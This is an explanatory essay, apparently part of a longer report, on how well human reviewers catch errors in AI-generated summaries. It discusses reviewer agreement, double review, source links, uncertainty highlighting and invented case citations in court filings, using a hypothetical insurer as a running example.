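A manual may not be enough to make reviewers agree. The seven teams in the document-review test had a coding manual and about three hours of training on the case, but pairs of teams still disagreed on a quarter of families on average. The tax-law experts had written their own rules and practised applying them, which probably mattered as much as having written rules.

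Some subjects are also harder to define than others. In the Enron exercise, senior lawyers wrote guidelines for every request. Grossman and Cormack report that these lawyers overturned only 2.5% of the first reviewers' "relevant" verdicts on fantasy football but 54% of those on energy schedules and bids.

A clear rule can also make reviewers agree on the wrong answer. If the insurer told them to ignore claims more than three years old, the windscreen dispute would disappear, but so would any warning about a customer who claims for a stolen car every four years.

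### Double review and adjudication

In double review, as in the double reading of mammograms, an adjudicator settles disagreements. For the insurer's two reviewers, this would raise the number of errors caught from 10 to 15 if the adjudicator decides correctly. The adjudicator would have to review only 10 summaries, which would take two and a half hours.

A second full check doubles the time spent reviewing each summary. With 100 hours a week, the insurer could check 400 summaries once or 200 twice. If each reviewer catches half of the errors in the summaries they check, single review would catch about 4 of the 8 errors in 400 summaries, while double review would catch 3 of the 4 errors in 200. The insurer would catch more errors with single review, and should probably reserve double review for the largest claims.

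Double review also can't correct an error that both reviewers miss, because the adjudicator never sees it. In the Verizon sample, both new teams rejected 139 of the 488 documents that the original lawyers had marked as relevant. None of the 139 went to adjudication, so the process couldn't establish whether the original lawyers or the new teams were right.

Adjudication raised agreement with the original lawyers to 80%, from 76% and 72% for the separate teams, largely because the final list was shorter. That list included only 44% of the documents that the original lawyers considered relevant, a smaller share than either team had found alone. An organisation that judged adjudication by raw agreement would have counted the result as an improvement.

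### Repeating a question to the same reviewer

Adjudicators can be inconsistent too. Grossman reconsidered ten of her decisions from the Enron exercise without seeing her earlier verdicts. She repeated five, reversed three and called the other two documents arguable. These were the cases that Cormack had disputed or found arguable, so they are weak evidence about her ordinary decisions. But they show that an expert may decide a borderline case differently on a second review.

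Giving reviewers some items twice is an easy way to test for this. If a reviewer gives the same verdict both times but a colleague consistently gives a different one, the two probably apply different standards or hold different views. If the reviewer changes their own verdict, the cause is more likely a lapse or a borderline case. Barnett and Godjevac cite a 2006 study by Resnik and colleagues in which people assigning codes to radiology notes matched their own earlier codes 64% of the time and each other's 47% of the time. Much of the disagreement between coders therefore seems to have come from each person's own inconsistency.

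The physicians in the clinical study rated six answers again at the end. When they judged whole answers, they repeated their earlier verdict 97% of the time on correctness, 86% on relevance, and only 47% on whether the answer communicated the risks, even though the researchers had merged the five possible ratings into three before comparing them. Six answers are too few for firm conclusions, but the low figure suggests that the physicians' disagreement with one another about missing warnings did not come mainly from settled differences of opinion.

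Models need the same test. Piccioli and colleagues ran their system twice on 50 judgments with identical settings. On a score where 100% means two lists match exactly, the two runs scored 78% for legal issues and 73% for citations. The two human experts scored 88% and 97% with each other, though on fewer judgments. The comparison used the model's raw output, so some of the difference in citations probably came from invented citations that the system's filter would have removed. If the insurer uses a model as a second reviewer, it should find out how often the model's answers change between identical runs before treating a disagreement between the model and a person as informative.

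The insurer could slip ten old summaries a week back into its human reviewers' queue, at least a month after the first check so that the reviewers are less likely to remember them. This would take 2.5 hours a week. It would reveal erratic reviewers but not consistent mistakes. A reviewer who never opens the policy schedule could approve the same summary twice without noticing that the policy had lapsed, and still get a perfect score for consistency.

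## Whether attached evidence helps reviewers find errors

The insurer's four reviewers could check all 1,000 summaries a week if source links cut a 15-minute check to four minutes. This estimate assumes that reviewers open the links and catch the same share of errors as before. Experiments can test both assumptions, but many studies of attached evidence measure other things.

Adding evidence links to its summaries helps the insurer only if reviewers catch more errors per hour of review, without too many extra false alarms. Reviewers may like the links and still approve the same mistakes. They may trust the summaries less but approve them anyway because 40 more are waiting. They may also change how they work, for example by opening more pages, without noticing more errors.

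These outcomes are easy to confuse. Kelley and colleagues list proposed interfaces that use warnings, displayed reasoning or apologies, and note that these often improve measures such as "error detection rates, speed, and favorability". But an interface can be popular and help people work faster while making them miss more errors, as happened with AI-written explanations in one experiment described below.

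### Whether people like the evidence

Lin and colleagues had eight people rate passages from police reports, legal documents, research papers and financial documents. Some passages came from BLIP, which searches for the smallest passage that reproduces a model's answer, and others came from an ordinary similarity search. BLIP's average usefulness ranged from 4.1 to 5 out of 5, depending on the type of document, compared with 2.8 to 3.3 for the similarity search. BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 38% for the similarity search. BLIP's lead in usefulness was smallest on police reports, the material that prompted the project.

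These ratings don't show whether anyone caught more errors. A passage can seem useful and still support a wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues also report a "human review effort" of 3% to 12% of the document for BLIP, compared with 26% to 36% when GPT-4o picked the passages. They calculated these figures from the length of the passages, assuming that people read the whole document whenever a passage fails to reproduce the answer, and did not measure reading time.

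Trust is also a poor measure of success, because more trust is good only if the text is accurate. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text made legal experts trust the system more and edit faster. They may have edited faster because they found mistakes sooner or because they looked for fewer of them.

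### Lower trust without more editing

PaperTrail, which matches claims in an answer with claims in research papers, had the opposite effect on trust. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism.

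Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, and the researchers varied which came first. The simpler interface also had source links, and people could click a highlighted sentence to see the matching text from the paper. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of evidence and had no condition without evidence.

| Average result | Simple source links | PaperTrail |
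| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on evidence and related features | 8.26 | 12.47 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. With the simple links, people who trusted the model more edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, people's stated trust was almost uncorrelated with how much they edited (0.06).

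Editing is measured by the number of words changed, which doesn't show whether people corrected errors. Someone who fixed a wrong crew size by changing one number would seem to rely on the model almost completely, and would seem much more independent after rewriting a paragraph that was already correct. Lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but the edits could still have been better or worse.

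Time pressure probably contributed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked participants to aim for 20 minutes per task, and more than half of them mentioned the lack of time. The system was also slow to respond. One participant reported relying on the AI more and checking less because of the time limit. Another asked questions to verify the model's answers but left the draft unchanged.

Clutter was the other common complaint. One participant, using a small laptop, could read only a line or two at a time in PaperTrail's nested windows. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because delays had stopped them from using the evidence, so the results may understate how much slow software hinders users. The experiment didn't vary the time limit or the amount of information on the screen, so it can't show how much either mattered.

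### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer, which could explain why they leave a text alone even when they distrust it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easier.

Their experiments support this. When a task took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. In further experiments, participants gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

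The insurer can estimate how long it takes to find an error. Suppose each of its 20 wrong summaries contains one wrong claim. If each of the 1,000 summaries contains 20 claims, about one claim in 1,000 is wrong. At 45 seconds per claim, a reviewer would spend 12.5 hours for each wrong claim they came across. If links cut this to 12 seconds per claim, the reviewer would still spend more than three hours. A reviewer who approves everything unread spends almost no time and may never be found out. The insurer may therefore also have to reward careful checking, perhaps by planting errors to see who catches them.

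The PaperTrail result partly fits this account, because the system gave people more reasons to doubt the draft without making it easier to use. But participants reported almost the same mental workload with both interfaces, so extra effort can't be the whole explanation.

### Errors caught per hour

Other experiments have found that explanations increase over-reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could also make people more cautious.

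These findings are compatible with the view that reviewers check less when checking takes more effort, if explanations differ in what they let people check. An explanation that exposes a mistake saves the reviewer effort, while a fluent argument for the model's answer mainly makes it easier to agree.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, come closest to measuring errors caught per hour. They recruited 162 members of the US public to judge 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One correct answer was that feeding predators had reduced attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a model's explanation.

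The published averages are enough to work out the miss rate. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accept is

*x* = (0.3 − *accuracy* + *acceptance*) / 0.6

where *accuracy* is the share of judgements that were right and *acceptance* is the share of all answers that people accepted. The last three rows of the table are calculations from the averages, and the hourly figures are rough because the times cover only correct judgements.

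| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Errors caught per hour | 17 | 26 | 17 |

People with explanations judged nearly twice as many answers per hour as people with the full article, but caught no more errors. People with the three paragraphs caught about 50% more. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but it hides this difference in errors caught, because people who accept nearly every answer will be right about most of them if most are correct.

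The rates also imply a sensitivity of between 1.8 and 2.0 for every group, so the groups were about equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones. The evidence mainly changed how suspicious they were. The useful result for the insurer is that short passages saved more than a quarter of the time with little loss of accuracy.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that model to justify the answers, so its explanations were a hard test for readers. The model still sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A model that judged the answers neutrally might do less harm. Unlike the insurer's reviewers, participants who saw explanations or paragraphs also couldn't open the full article.

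Results in practice might be worse than in the experiment. The researchers discarded responses from people who had opened too little of the evidence, so the experiment measures the effect of evidence on people who look at it. Nearly a third of the answers were wrong, which probably kept people more alert than the insurer's 2% error rate would. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats, people with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations. They also did somewhat better than those with paragraphs, though that could be chance. A claim summary draws on a whole file, so it is closer to these harder cases.

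### Pointing readers to doubtful sentences

An interface can mark the sentences that most need checking, rather than leaving the reviewer to choose which links to open. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for summaries of many documents. The interface splits each sentence into claims and retrieves possible evidence, and a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. Each sentence's background colour shows its mix of labels. In one example, a summary describes Hurricane Harvey as a Category 5 storm at landfall. The colours mark the sentence as partly contradicted, and selecting the claim brings up the passages that describe the storm as Category 4.

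Eighteen people tested three versions of this interface on collections of 60 news articles, answering ten questions with each. Every version had the same colours, links and explanations, and only the arrangement of the articles differed.

| Arrangement of the articles | Correct answers out of 10 | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list | 6.33 | 12.25 |
| A map that groups similar articles | 8.61 | 10.68 |
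| A map that follows the summary | 8.61 | 8.24 |

The map that follows the summary doubled the number of correct answers per hour, from about 31 to 63. But most of the improvement came from questions about coverage, such as which topics the articles discussed. For finding a contradicted claim, the map of similar articles gave a barely significant gain of 17 percentage points. The overall difference between the three arrangements on that task was not significant. Neither map reliably helped people find claims that lacked evidence. Because everyone saw the coloured sentences, the experiment doesn't test whether the colours help.

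Marking some sentences can also make people neglect the others. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how uncertain a model is about each part of its answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Methods that look for inconsistency between repeated answers can miss a mistake that the model makes every time. If it always misreads $8,400 as $4,800, for example, the wrong figure will look certain.

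*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking it on relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. But Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite other experiments in which highlighting helped people catch errors, so the effect probably depends heavily on the design. The insurer could use the colours to decide which claims reviewers check first, but shouldn't let them skip the rest.

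Organising an agent's run record for reviewers has had similarly mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made people slightly faster at checking what an agent had done, but it did not meaningfully improve their judgements, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

### False citations in court filings

Lawyers have used a form of source link, the case citation, for centuries. It names a decision and where to find it, so a judge, an opponent or the lawyer who files the brief can look it up. Even so, judges keep receiving citations of cases that don't exist.

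Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The total was 712 eleven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In the United States, lawyers accounted for about 40% of 1,058 cases by June 2026 (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). People without a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and many decisions are available only in paid databases. Lawyers are trained to look up cases and have a professional duty to do so, so their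 cases are better evidence that people will not open a link even when doing so is easy.

Charlotin's database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It doesn't include false citations that lawyers check and delete, or those that nobody notices, so the total can't show how often lawyers check citations or what share of false ones they catch. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

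The number of cases may also be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature, supports this for academic references. But in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found no steady improvement across eight generations of free ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 still had a hallucination rate of 6.57% on legal citations. If the decline is real, it may be because models are inventing fewer cases rather than because lawyers are opening more links.

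### Real cases that do not support the claim

Hicks describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million records and flags those it can't find. It doesn't check whether a real case supports the point it's cited for, so someone still has to read the case carefully.

Liu and colleagues tested how much of that reading a model can do. They built a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and planted five kinds of false citation. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught these shares:

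| Error | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a case with a different name | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The result for page numbers was poor because free databases often omit the official ones. The other results suggest that a model can do much of the careful reading, though it still missed about one in six misrepresented cases. The figures do not include false alarms, which would matter in a brief with 50 correct citations.

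Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 known errors in real filings, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. If GPT-5's catch rates held for these errors, it would find about 91% of them. That estimate is probably optimistic, because misrepresented cases are harder for courts to notice and so may be undercounted.

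A citation can also be accurate but useless. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a document, probably written by a chatbot, that cited and described the law accurately, but none of that law was relevant to the case. Hicks cites research in which models dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, and a missing argument has no citation to check.

Some judges have responded by making it harder to skip the check. One ordered a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every filing, confirming that the lawyer had personally checked all citations and quotations. Another ordered a man representing himself to file a paper copy of every source he cited. The sworn statement raises the penalty for not checking, and filing copies requires someone to find each source, but neither guarantees that anyone reads the sources.

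The citations still helped in these disputes because they gave judges and opponents something specific to look up, which made the fabrications easier to expose. Similarly, a link that the insurer's own reviewer ignores could help a claims handler or a customer find the mistake later.

### When evidence should help

A reviewer catches an error through a source link only if several things go right. The error has to be in a claim that has a link, the reviewer has to open it, the page has to reveal the mistake, and the reviewer has to notice. If these steps are independent, the share of errors caught is

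*C* = *l* × *o* × *s* × *n*

where *l* is the share of errors in linked claims, *o* is the share of links opened, *s* is the share of those links that reveal the mistake, and *n* is the share of revealed mistakes that the reviewer notices.

Suppose 15 of the insurer's 20 wrong summaries have an error in a linked claim, and the other 5 leave something out. If reviewers open 80% of the links, 90% of those lead to the right line, and reviewers notice 80% of the mistakes there, they will catch about 9 of the 20 errors (43%). Opening every link would raise this to about 11. If reviewers still opened 80% of the links but also had an equally effective check for omissions, they would catch about 12.

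The formula suggests four conditions for useful evidence, which researchers have tested to different degrees:

| Condition | Why it should help | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is specific | The reviewer can see the relevant line without a search | Partly tested. Short passages saved time in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, but finer links did not change editing in the one by Martin-Boyle and colleagues |
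| It is quick to open | More reviewers will look | Partly tested. Vasconcelos et al. found less over-reliance when explanations were easier to use, but court filings show that easy access is not enough |
| It is independent of the model's own account | The page can contradict the model | Best tested. Kim and colleagues and Irons and colleagues both found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers |
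| It comes with a check for omissions | Some errors have no claim to link | Barely tested. Xu and colleagues found better judgements about coverage, but did not test whether people notice one crucial missing fact |

The evidence can still be independent if a model chooses the link, as long as the reviewer sees the garage's estimate itself and not the model's description of it.

Specific links can lead reviewers straight past an omission, so the insurer should have them check for omissions before they open the links.

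None of these experiments combined all four conditions, and none tested professional reviewers when only 2% of outputs were wrong. The insurer could run its own trial by planting errors, including omissions, and attaching links to a random subset of the summaries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, it would need about 90 planted errors with links and 90 without. At ten planted errors a week, the trial would take about 18 weeks. The insurer should also record false alarms and the time spent on each summary.

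### Finding the cause and correcting related outputs

Run records and review records can be worth keeping even if they don't improve the first check. After a reviewer finds the $4,800 mistake, the run record can help engineers find its cause. If the model never received the garage's estimate, they need to fix the document search, but if it did, they can look for a fault in how the model reads the estimate.

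The records also help the insurer find other summaries with the same fault. Suppose the garage recently changed the layout of its estimates, and the model now reads the wrong line. From the run records, the insurer might find that 35 of the past month's 4,000 summaries used an estimate in the new layout. With links, rechecking the repair total in those 35 would take about seven minutes, compared with more than 13 hours for all 4,000.

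Errors can spread for years when nobody traces them. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* describes a 2024 notice in which a US appeals court reminded lawyers to check their filings. The notice cited the wrong rule, one on bankruptcy appeals, apparently because someone left out a digit. There is no evidence that AI was involved. A law firm repeated the mistake in its own analysis, another judge referred to the same rule, and the court still had not corrected the notice more than two years later.

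Legal databases have handled invented cases better. In 2023, a judge attached the text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to a decision punishing the lawyers who had cited it. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis at first included the text with working links, some of which led to other invented cases. Within days, both had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Both services now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspect citations and try to avoid linking those citations. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, to describe the danger of invented cases.

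The insurer could use its review records to narrow its correction further. If they showed that reviewers had already compared the repair total with the garage's estimate in 20 of the 35 summaries, the insurer could recheck the other 15 first. It could then correct any wrong payments, including overpayments that no customer would report.
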